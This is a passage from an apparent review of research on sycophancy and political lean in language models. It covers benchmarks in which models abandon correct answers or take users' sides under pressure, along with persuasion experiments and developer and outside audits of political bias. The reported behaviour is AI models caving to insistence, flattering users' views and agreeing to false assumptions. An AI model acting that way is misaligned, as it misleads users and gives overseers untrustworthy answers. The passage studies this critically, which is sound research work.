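The large models did well in the debates, but every model did much worse at challenging stereotypes or factual mistakes than the best did at debating. Part of the reason is that a model scores zero if it answers the opening question without objecting, before the user has applied any pressure. The low scores therefore include both models that gave in and models that never objected. For the factual mistakes, the researchers went back to cases where a model had failed to object at first and asked it directly whether the assumption was true. Depending on the model, it correctly said no in 51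 to 75% of these cases, so it had the knowledge but hadn't used it. In the other cases, it may not have known.

DeepSeek-r1 and o3-mini are *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They did better in all three scenarios than their makers' ordinary chat models, DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-4o. When the chat models failed, they tended to accept the user's assumption immediately, whereas the reasoning models more often set out arguments and context before agreeing with the user. Sometimes the reasoning models gave a long explanation instead of a correction. When a user wondered whether anyone even lived in Crimea, one explained the region's geopolitics without addressing the false belief.

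The other six models were base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to converse. If preference training makes models more agreeable, base models should hold out longer, and in the debates the small ones did. After one disagreement, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its stance 94% of the time, compared with 45% for the conversational version. Among the larger models the gap nearly vanished, and for Qwen2.5 72B it reversed. Base models also tended to repeat the same text turn after turn, which may explain some of their steadiness. On stereotypes they usually held out a little longer, and on factual mistakes there was no clear pattern. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference training amplifies sycophancy, which seems fair for small models but much less certain for large ones.

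The debate scores have another weakness as evidence about political argument. The model defends a side because the researchers told it to, so a high score partly measures how well it follows instructions. The user also never argues, so a model could score 4.9 and still be misled by the resident's four questions.

### Correct answers under eight kinds of pressure

Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in shuffled order. Two only expressed doubt or disagreement, two put forward a wrong answer, one appealed to the model's feelings, and one was rude. The other two claimed expertise or said most people disagreed.

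Since the researchers challenged only correct answers, accuracy starts at 100%. The table shows how far it fell on average over the eight rounds. The last column is the paper's count of questions on which a model flipped, divided by the number it first answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Correct answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5 | 5% |
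| Grok 3 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 13% |
| Qwen 3 | 5.0 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 13.7 | 52% |

GPT-4o, the older chat model used as a baseline, lost 8.7 points. Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate under challenge than on their first answers, and suggest that these models used the extra rounds to correct errors. The figures aren't evidence of this, because the researchers didn't challenge a model on any question it had first got wrong.

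The two columns differ so much because most flips were temporary. In all nine models, the most common pattern was to abandon the correct answer for at least two rounds and then return to it. Claude 4.5 did this on 173 questions, and on another 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times. Whether a user ends up with the right answer can therefore depend on when the conversation stops.

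Suggesting a particular wrong answer had the strongest or second-strongest effect on every model. Claiming expertise had the least effect on most of them. Claude 4.5 was especially susceptible to the claim that most people disagreed, while the GPT models were more affected by emotional appeals and rudeness.

The paper also sorts the failures into five types and reports that "self-doubt" and "social conformity" account for half. These labels mostly describe which message came before the model changed its answer, not what went wrong inside the model. A change after a simple expression of doubt is classed as self-doubt, and a change after a claim about experts or the majority is classed as social conformity. Another type, "reasoning fatigue", is defined as wavering repeatedly or collapsing late, so it is unsurprising that the researchers found it in the models that wavered most.

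Long reasoning may make models steadier. Eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly steadier than GPT-4o on the researchers' main score, which penalises early failures most, but the differences were small to moderate. GPT-4o is also an older model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that had changed since. The pairs in SYCON-Bench are slightly better evidence because each compares two models from the same developer, and they show the same pattern.

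Longer pressure did not reliably make models less accurate either. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 98% in the first round to 86% in the eighth, but GPT-5.1's rose from 97% to almost 100%. Other experiments also had conflicting results. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models were more likely to give up answers they knew when the user's opinions came over several rounds than when they came in one. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that pressure over several turns made the models' reasoning less sycophantic than pressure in a single turn on every set of questions but one.

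### Political positions after reading, moral ones after discussion

Geng and colleagues directly tested whether reading changes models' political views. They asked six models 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics, each with two possible answers. The models then read long texts connected with political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words at a time, or researched the same material on the web. Half of the material leaned conservative and half progressive. Afterwards the researchers asked the questions again.

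They also tested behaviour by giving the model a task and a choice of tools or actions that each implied a position on an issue, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests a view about veganism. The table gives the percentage of answers and of actions that changed.

| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
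| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The models' behaviour changed as well as their stated beliefs, but not to the same extent. After reading, Gemini changed its actions about twice as often as its answers. After research, GPT-5 barely changed its answers but still changed a tenth of its actions. An assistant may therefore already be acting differently even if it gives the same opinion as before when asked.

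Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of the texts' influence than the number of changes, because random variation would not keep moving stated positions towards the politics of the text. The positions moved further after conservative texts, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move that way.

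The study's larger and better-known figures come from discussions between two models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, which ask whether to help with a possibly harmful request. The researchers picked cases on which the two models disagreed. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of debates, and in 61 to 73% when the other model was told to persuade it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer in 15 to 29%.

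GPT-5's figure may overstate how easily argument can move it to a worse answer. Claude often refused the safety questions, and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's shifts may therefore have been towards caution, and some may have been justified.

The researchers also compared five methods of persuasion. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on facts, in 64.4% when it cited respected people and in 62.9% when it appealed to social norms. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its position more often when the other model cited respected people (42.2%) than when it relied on facts (37.8%). If good evidence were the main reason the models changed position, facts would probably have a clearer lead, although facts alone can rarely settle a moral dilemma.

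In one-sided persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, but their behavior kept changing as the conversation approached ten rounds. A five-turn test that measures only stated opinions could miss these later changes in behavior.

### Arguing both sides of a political question

The Brazilian experiment by Nogueira and colleagues is the closest to the resident's conversation, because its simulated users argue about politics and adapt to the assistant's replies. To find out when assistants began to agree with the user, the researchers also had a judge model assess every reply in a sample of about 300 conversations. The assistant's stance stayed the same from the first turn to the fifth in fewer than a third of them.

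When users who had stated a view kept asking for the assistant's opinion, the share of replies that took the user's side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. When users argued instead, the share rose from 41% to 78%.

That starting figure is hard to explain by small agreements adding up, because in about four in ten of the arguments the assistant agreed in its first reply, when it had no earlier concessions to be consistent with. The later rise from 41% to 78% could come from accumulated agreements, but new arguments or plain persistence would produce the same curve.

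The researchers also tested whether the arguer's skill matters by having three models of different ability play the user. When the assistant had been neutral with an undecided user, the strongest arguer, Claude Opus 4.6, won it over in 84% of cases, and the weakest, a small Brazilian model called Sabiazinho-4, did so in 77%. When the assistant already leaned one way and the user argued the other, the rates were 71% and 59%.

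So assistants with a position to defend do respond somewhat to the quality of the argument, which is a point in their favour. But even the weakest arguer overturned more than half of the existing positions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking were much harder to move, giving way only 6 to 27% of the time, whoever was arguing. Nobody checked whether the arguments that succeeded were sound, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the stronger arguers had better arguments or better rhetoric.

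### Giving in or learning something

Counting flips doesn't distinguish a model that caves in from one that accepts new evidence. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. In one of their examples, which resembles the case of the regulator, a team lead is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that intent is unproven if the user only demands loyalty, but change its mind if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

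To see how a flip count handles the second kind of case, they ran 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid evidence partway through, using GPT-5.6-Luna, and scored them by SYCON-Bench's method, which recorded flips in 25. Their own judge, also a language model, found nothing wrong with 14 of those, because the assistant had updated correctly. It also found fault with 9 of the 30 conversations that had no flip, because the assistant had accommodated the user throughout without changing sides, much like in the middle of the resident's conversation. The comparison is a little unfair to SYCON-Bench, which wasn't designed for such scenarios.

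Pulipaka and colleagues then tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios about sycophancy. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and adapted them to the model's replies. With an ordinary system prompt, the share of conversations with at least a mild failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The most common failure was dropping a supported position under pressure alone, which happened in a third of conversations on average. These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had made a test model fail.

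They report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds up over the conversation. If failures were spread evenly across the five replies in each conversation, 80% would come after the first, so the build-up is real but smaller than it sounds.

None of the eight models ever refused to update on good evidence, even when the system prompt told them to put accuracy first. This is encouraging because the small models that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pressure also ignored corrections. But the scenarios covered everyday topics such as work, health and family, and the evidence in them was clearer than political evidence usually is.

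Developers publish some results of their own tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity, on which the model gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety testing, according to Anthropic. These statements compare each model with an earlier one from the same company, so they show how performance changed but not how good it is. Safety testing also deals largely with harmful requests, and a model could refuse all of them and still agree with a user that the officials are murderers.

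### Simulated users and model judges

In all of these experiments, a script or a language model plays the user, which makes the pressure repeatable but doesn't show how real people argue. The choice of model seems to make only a small difference. When Nogueira and colleagues ran the same conversation twice with the same simulated user, the verdicts matched 79% of the time. When they used a different simulated user, the verdicts matched about 73% of the time. Most of the variation came from chance within the conversation. A verdict on one assistant and one topic is therefore unreliable, but averages over many topics are much steadier.

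The judge models are a bigger worry. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older sycophancy test called SycEval, having two models judge the same set of answers to 400 questions. GPT-4o labeled 93 answers sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 40, but both labeled only 29 of the same answers sycophantic. The questions were in mathematics and medicine and had reference answers, which ought to make judging easiest. SYCON-Bench also relies on GPT-4o, though its human check was reassuring for the debates. In the Brazilian experiment, four judge models gave the same verdict on 70% of conversations. Most of the disagreements were about whether an assistant was neutral or leaning to one side, which is often what a political study needs to measure.

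Most of the conversations are also short, at five to ten turns. A newer test called SPINE goes up to 25, but as Pulipaka and colleagues describe it, the user cross-examines the model almost without pause, which few people would do. Wang and Koch's results suggest that findings about facts may not carry over to moral or political questions, so a model that defends the boiling point of water may be less steady about a wealth tax.

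The designs also differ in how far they apply the four tests for an unjustified shift.

| Experiment | Insistence without reasons | Mirror-image argument | Different order of steps | Whole argument in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYCON-Bench | Yes, in the debates | No | No | No, but it puts some false assumptions to the model directly |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in most messages | No | Shuffles the kinds of pressure, not the steps of an argument | No |
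| Geng and colleagues | Partly, by comparing ways of persuading | Partly, with conservative and progressive texts | No | No |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Partly, by comparing asking with arguing | Yes, with a neutral user as well | No | No |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Yes, with separate scenarios for new evidence | No | No | No |

The two empty columns matter most for the resident's method. He got four narrow answers first and revealed the conclusion only at the end. The simulated users in the Brazilian experiment announced their side in the first message, and those in SYCON-Bench's debates never built an argument. To find out whether the small agreements themselves sway the assistant, someone would have to present the same political argument both step by step and all at once, and compare how often the assistant gives in.

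## How consistent models' political positions are to begin with

An extreme conclusion is one that the same assistant would not endorse in a new conversation, so the definition works only if new conversations give dependable answers. Suppose an assistant, asked directly whether a regulator is guilty of mass murder, answers no in 70% of new conversations and yes in 30%. The probability that two such conversations disagree, with no argument in either, is

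2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

A researcher who compared one direct answer with one answer given after an argument would then find a difference 42% of the time, even if the argument had no effect.

A model's political positions can be consistent in three senses. The model may give the same answer when asked the same question twice, it may give the same answer when the wording or format changes, or its positions on different issues may all belong to one political side. A model can be consistent in one sense but not another.

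Researchers have mainly used three methods to measure models' political positions. The first is questionnaires with fixed answers, usually written for people, which makes it easy to compare models with voters. The second is open-ended tasks, in which the model writes an essay, speech or blog post and a judge decides which side the text takes. This is closer to how people use assistants, but the result depends on the judge. The third is paired requests, in which researchers ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides and compare the two replies, so nobody has to decide where the political centre is.

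### One proposition, two answers

In early 2024, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when researchers asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when they asked for its view. The proposition comes from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents must agree or disagree with each statement, either mildly or strongly.

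In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tried ten versions of the opening question on two models. GPT-3.5's answers were contradictory on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B's on 14. Changing only the wording moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the compass, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz website's 2020 chart. Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter throughout, so the wording affected how far they leaned much more than which way.

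The answer format also mattered. Ten of the twelve earlier studies the researchers reviewed had required models to pick one of the four options. Without that requirement, three of the four GPT models tested never picked one. Most replies that didn't pick an option included a disclaimer about having no opinions, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then told the models that the user would lose his job, or that his grandmother would die, unless they chose. The GPT-4 models still hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models, which had obeyed a plain instruction, stopped complying once the researchers added the threats. If a model picks a side only when forced, it is hard to know what the choice reveals about it.

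When the researchers asked instead for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual questionnaire answer on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that some of the questionnaire answers reflected a habit of choosing "agree" rather than a political position. When the researchers varied the writing request, GPT-3.5 still took contradictory stances on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

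Language can have a similar effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zhou and Zhang asked GPT the same questions in English and in simplified Chinese. GPT was less critical on American issues when asked in English and on Chinese issues when asked in Chinese.

These were older models, and Röttger and colleagues expected better training to make later ones more consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the quiz because David Rozado found in 2024 that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. The paper limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz, which is sensible, because agreement between questionnaires can't show what a model will write when it isn't given four answers to choose from.

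### Stances in ordinary writing

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) then built a much larger test, *IssueBench*, from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of real conversations. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 requests for help with writing, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. They phrased each issue in a neutral form such as "capitalism", a positive one such as "capitalism being good", and a negative one, then combined these with the requests to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran eight models from late 2024 on prompts made from a sample of 1,000 of the requests, and used a Llama model to classify the stance of every text the models wrote.

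All eight models had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues when these were worded neutrally. GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues and leaned for or against on 111 of those. It consistently stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it usually praised gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are also divided. "Clear" is a modest standard, since only half of a model's texts on an issue have to fall into the same category.

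The models also resembled each other closely. The two biggest differences concerned China, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable to the country's political system and more often neutral about its internet restrictions. The researchers also compared the models on 20 issues with American voters who had answered questions on a popular politics website. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten of these issues, the models were further from the middle than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models were at about −0.5. However, the website's respondents were volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics.

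Adding a few words to the request was enough to override most of these defaults. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 issues when asked to, and consistently wrote against on 197. The model was following instructions, so these results don't measure sycophancy. But the more a model favoured something by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text about it when asked to (a correlation of −0.65). A strong default therefore seems somewhat harder to override, at least with a one-line instruction.

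### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

Political scientists have spent decades working out how to place people on a common political scale. Aldahoul and colleagues applied their methods to 43 models. They avoid the word "bias", since it implies an agreed neutral point to deviate from, and speak instead of a pattern of expressed positions. In the latest version of their study, the models answered in three roles:

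- as members of Congress, voting on 1,221 bills that 1,327 real members had voted on since 2007;
- as Supreme Court justices, deciding 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026;
- as voters, answering 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans.

The scaling places members of Congress close together if they nearly always vote the same way, and it places a model near the members it votes like. For the voters, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the single line along which people's answers differ most. That line ran from strong Democrats to strong Republicans and accounted for 32% of the variation in the answers.

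The results depended heavily on the role. As legislators, the models were spread between the parties on the main partisan scale but were liberal on civil rights. As justices, most were moderate, agreeing about equally often with the appointees of both parties, though none was as conservative as John Roberts. As voters, all were on the Democratic side, and GPT-4o was well beyond the average strong Democrat. The models' ranking also changed with the role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern.

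Aldahoul and colleagues then looked at individual issues. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Of the eight models they compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate. They conclude that a moderate average hides strong positions that cancel out, as it does in many voters.

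Their figures support this only in part. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and measured inconsistency by the variance of a model's answers. If *p* is the share of conservative answers, the variance is

1 − (2*p* − 1)² = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The score is 0 when every answer is on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, which means about 73% of their answers were on one side. The average model scored 0.60, or roughly 82% on one side, almost the same as strong partisans at 0.61. On the survey, most models looked like fairly loyal Democrats with some exceptions. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

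The models' votes on Supreme Court cases varied much more, with a median variance of 0.99. A case description rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one, so this may reflect confusion about the question more than mixed political views. The measure also counts any departure from a party's usual positions as inconsistency, even though someone can want both public healthcare and more police without contradicting herself.

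On repeated questions the models were very steady. The researchers had set the random element in the models' replies as low as it would go, however, and most consumer products don't. Rewording had a moderate effect. The researchers measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When they replaced "pretend you are a U.S. voter" with similar instructions, or dropped the role altogether, κ averaged about 0.7. They call the positions "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb. But if chance would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers matched, so about 14 of the 92 survey questions would get a different answer. That is too few to change the overall lean, but a claim about one particular answer might not hold if the instructions changed.

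They also looked for the source of the lean by comparing three base models with the versions trained for conversation. Two of the base models were near the political centre, and the third was near the centre in one survey and somewhat Democratic in the other. After training, all three moved towards the position of strong Democrats, and their answers became more uniform across issues. Three model families are a small sample, and base models can answer surveys in odd ways. The team had to exclude a fourth family because its base model always chose the first option.

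### The same lean in real questions

Bills and surveys differ from ordinary conversation, so Aldahoul and colleagues also asked five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three judge models labelled each reply conservative, neutral or liberal, and a label counted if at least two judges agreed. Between 64% and 80% of each newer model's replies were neutral. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for all five, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The gap for the original ChatGPT replies was 6 points.

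The judges agreed with each other only modestly (κ = 0.38). OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each had both a judge and a model being judged, although the study describes the judges as coming from laboratories whose models were not under evaluation. Some of the labels are also puzzling. Grok had the most conservative replies, 13.4%, and the researchers see a "libertarian-populist" profile in its mixture of positions. But by their own figures, around a third of those conservative replies were to requests for alternative histories involving the Nazis, and such replies are poor evidence of how a model would answer a question about taxes.

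### Whether a measured lean moves people

The same team ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Their 1,523 American participants considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to have no conversation or to talk for three minutes with one of two kinds of model. One kind was told to present both sides, and the other was chosen for its conservative or liberal position on that issue. The researchers sometimes told the chosen model to argue its side, and sometimes only to keep to the topic and behave naturally. Participants did not know which kind of model they had. They then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

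The table compares people who talked to conservative-leaning models with people who talked to liberal-leaning ones. An odds ratio above 1 means participants moved towards the model's side.

| Conversations | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 |
| Natural | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 |
| Steered, relative to natural | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 |

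Steering worked in both directions. Compared with people who had no conversation or a balanced one, those who talked to a model arguing the conservative side had 2.16 times the odds of ending on that side, while those who talked to a model arguing the liberal side had 0.65 times the odds of ending on the conservative side. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the interval excludes the smallest effect the researchers decided in advance would matter (an odds ratio of about 1.56). They stopped recruiting early because more participants were very unlikely to change that result.

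The 3.5-point figure, which the researchers compare favourably with campaign advertising, therefore combines an effect near zero with one above ten points. It would have been higher or lower if they had steered more or fewer of the conversations. The advertising studies mostly measured votes or opinions of candidates, which may be harder to shift than an answer about a policy proposal. Nobody checked how long the changes lasted.

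The null result doesn't prove that a model's lean is harmless. Only 50% of the natural conversations ended on the side the survey had predicted, compared with 60% of the steered ones, so the lean may have barely shown in three minutes of ordinary talk. The two groups of models also weren't far apart to begin with, since even the "conservative" ones were on the Democratic side of the voters' scale overall. The experiment does show that an instruction matters far more than a model's default lean. But the researchers never told a conservative-leaning model to argue the liberal side, or the reverse, so the experiment can't show whether a model argues less well against its own lean.

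Participants moved less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had predicted no difference and a pilot had suggested the opposite, so they think the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In one question about the US border, the user refers to "racist border militarization". In its conservative counterpart, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military. A grader model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without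 good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions pulled them the most. This is the closest the test comes to argument, because it shows that a user's tone can draw a model towards the user's side in a single reply. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the replies.

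OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so that percentage would be small even if replies in the political ones were often biased.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results for 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as persuasive essays for the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results.

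Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of replies. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with it on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

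Even-handedness is a reasonable goal for an assistant that helps people write, but it is an incomplete measure of resistance to argument, because an assistant that flattered a socialist and a libertarian equally well could score high. The Brazilian experiment defined sycophancy as agreeing with each of two opposed users. Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledge the other side, which helps a little. The figure was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5, though an assistant asked for a one-sided essay may have good reason to leave the other side out.

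Both companies scored one reply at a time, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its test. In one 2026 system card, Anthropic reports on political even-handedness and election integrity under separate headings. It describes the bias and integrity results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as similar to those of earlier models. According to the website AI Productivity, Anthropic published even-handedness scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

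The company does run some political tests over many turns. Besides the election-integrity conversations it introduced with Opus 5, it simulated coordinated influence operations, in which a user might gradually steer the model towards producing propaganda. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of those tests and Opus 4.7 in 94%, compared with at least 99.8% on single election prompts. The two sets of prompts differ in difficulty, so length alone may not explain the lower scores. These tests also concern misuse, so an assistant could pass them all and still let a sincere user argue it into calling an election official a traitor.

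### Audits from outside

For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked every question three times, each in a new conversation, and if a chatbot declined to answer, they reminded it up to five times that it had to choose. Most answered after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor.

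Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the social network Gab built to be conservative, was the most conservative on both quizzes but changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited mainly conservative outlets and still came out on the left. The researchers acknowledge that the quizzes can't capture long conversations.

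In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The figures below come from two articles about the results, The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

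| Model | Left only (%) | Right only (%) | Both sides (%) | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | one answer | the rest | about 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 | 63 |
| Gab's Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 0 | 57 | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 33 | 27 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

Grok and Gemini have the same average lean in the last column, but Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok took a side in nearly three out of four answers. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted the model on that subject. Musk has intervened before. In July 2025 he disliked Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead of misinformation.

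The percentages are all consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so one answer changes a score by about three points, and small gaps between models mean little. Sorting answers by political side is also a problem when one side has better evidence. The Decoder argues that on some of the topics, presenting a conservative answer as equally sound would misrepresent the science.

Anthropic's test, in which Claude was about 95% even-handed, measured something different in a different version of the model, so its results don't necessarily conflict with these. An assistant can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when someone asks it a question.

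Ordinary people notice the lean too. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans rated anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the two groups saw this slant in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. An accurate answer can still sound partisan, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong.

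Most of this work is American, but researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested several chatbots on statements from Danish election quizzes and concluded that people should not use them for political advice. Even within one country, a single left-right scale may leave out too much. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones, and they argue for measuring several dimensions at once.

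### No opinions, or a fair response to the question

This instability may mean that models have no political opinions. They have learned to continue many kinds of text, and the wording of a question affects which kind they produce. Röttger and colleagues think the models they tested fell between having no opinions and having a stable character, since some answers never changed and others looked like draws from a range of opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues similarly describe a model as having many patterns of response, depending on its role and instructions. On this reading, an assistant that changes its answer in response to an argument may not have held a position in the first place.

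The other reading is that different questions deserve different answers. A quiz that allows only "agree" or "disagree" calls for a cruder answer than an essay, and a judge ruling on a law has a different job from a voter who dislikes it. People's survey answers also shift with the wording, though Röttger and colleagues found much more extreme shifts in the models' answers.

Each reading is right about some cases, depending on whether the change in the question gives a reason for the change in the answer. Moving from a forced choice to an essay can give one, but asking for "thoughts" instead of a "view" on sex outside marriage does not, nor does asking in Chinese instead of English. The older models often failed by this standard. The newer ones in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues do better but are still not fully consistent.

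### What an average lean predicts

A model's political lean gives some idea of which arguments it will resist. In IssueBench, stronger defaults were harder to override. This agrees with the Brazilian experiment and with Wang and Koch's, where models moved less readily towards views further from their own. An assistant that leans left on healthcare should therefore be easier to persuade that insurers behave badly than that public hospitals do. OpenAI's finding about charged liberal questions fits this, but nobody seems to have tested the idea with left-wing and right-wing versions of the same argument over many turns.

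Assistants differ in how far they will eventually move. In the Brazilian experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom gave in to both of two opposed users, while the median assistant usually did. Average political lean is unlikely to explain this difference, because nearly all assistants lean the same way. We also can't tell from the average which side an assistant will start from on a given subject, as Mistral Large's views on policing show.

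It is even harder to predict whether a model will endorse a sweeping accusation, because the questionnaires mostly cover policies. A model's position on healthcare spending is little help in predicting whether it would call a medicines regulator a murderer. To find out whether argument had changed the answer the city's assistant gave, a tester would have to put that accusation to it in many new conversations, in several wordings, and see how often it agreed without any prior argument.

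## Studies of real people talking politics with assistants

Researchers have begun to use real participants to study how far an assistant follows people's political arguments and whether its agreement changes what they think. Scripted tests can't show either, partly because ordinary people wander off the subject, tell stories and give up early. Most of the research with real participants used old models, and four of the main experiments used GPT-4o or its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

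### How often people argue politics at all

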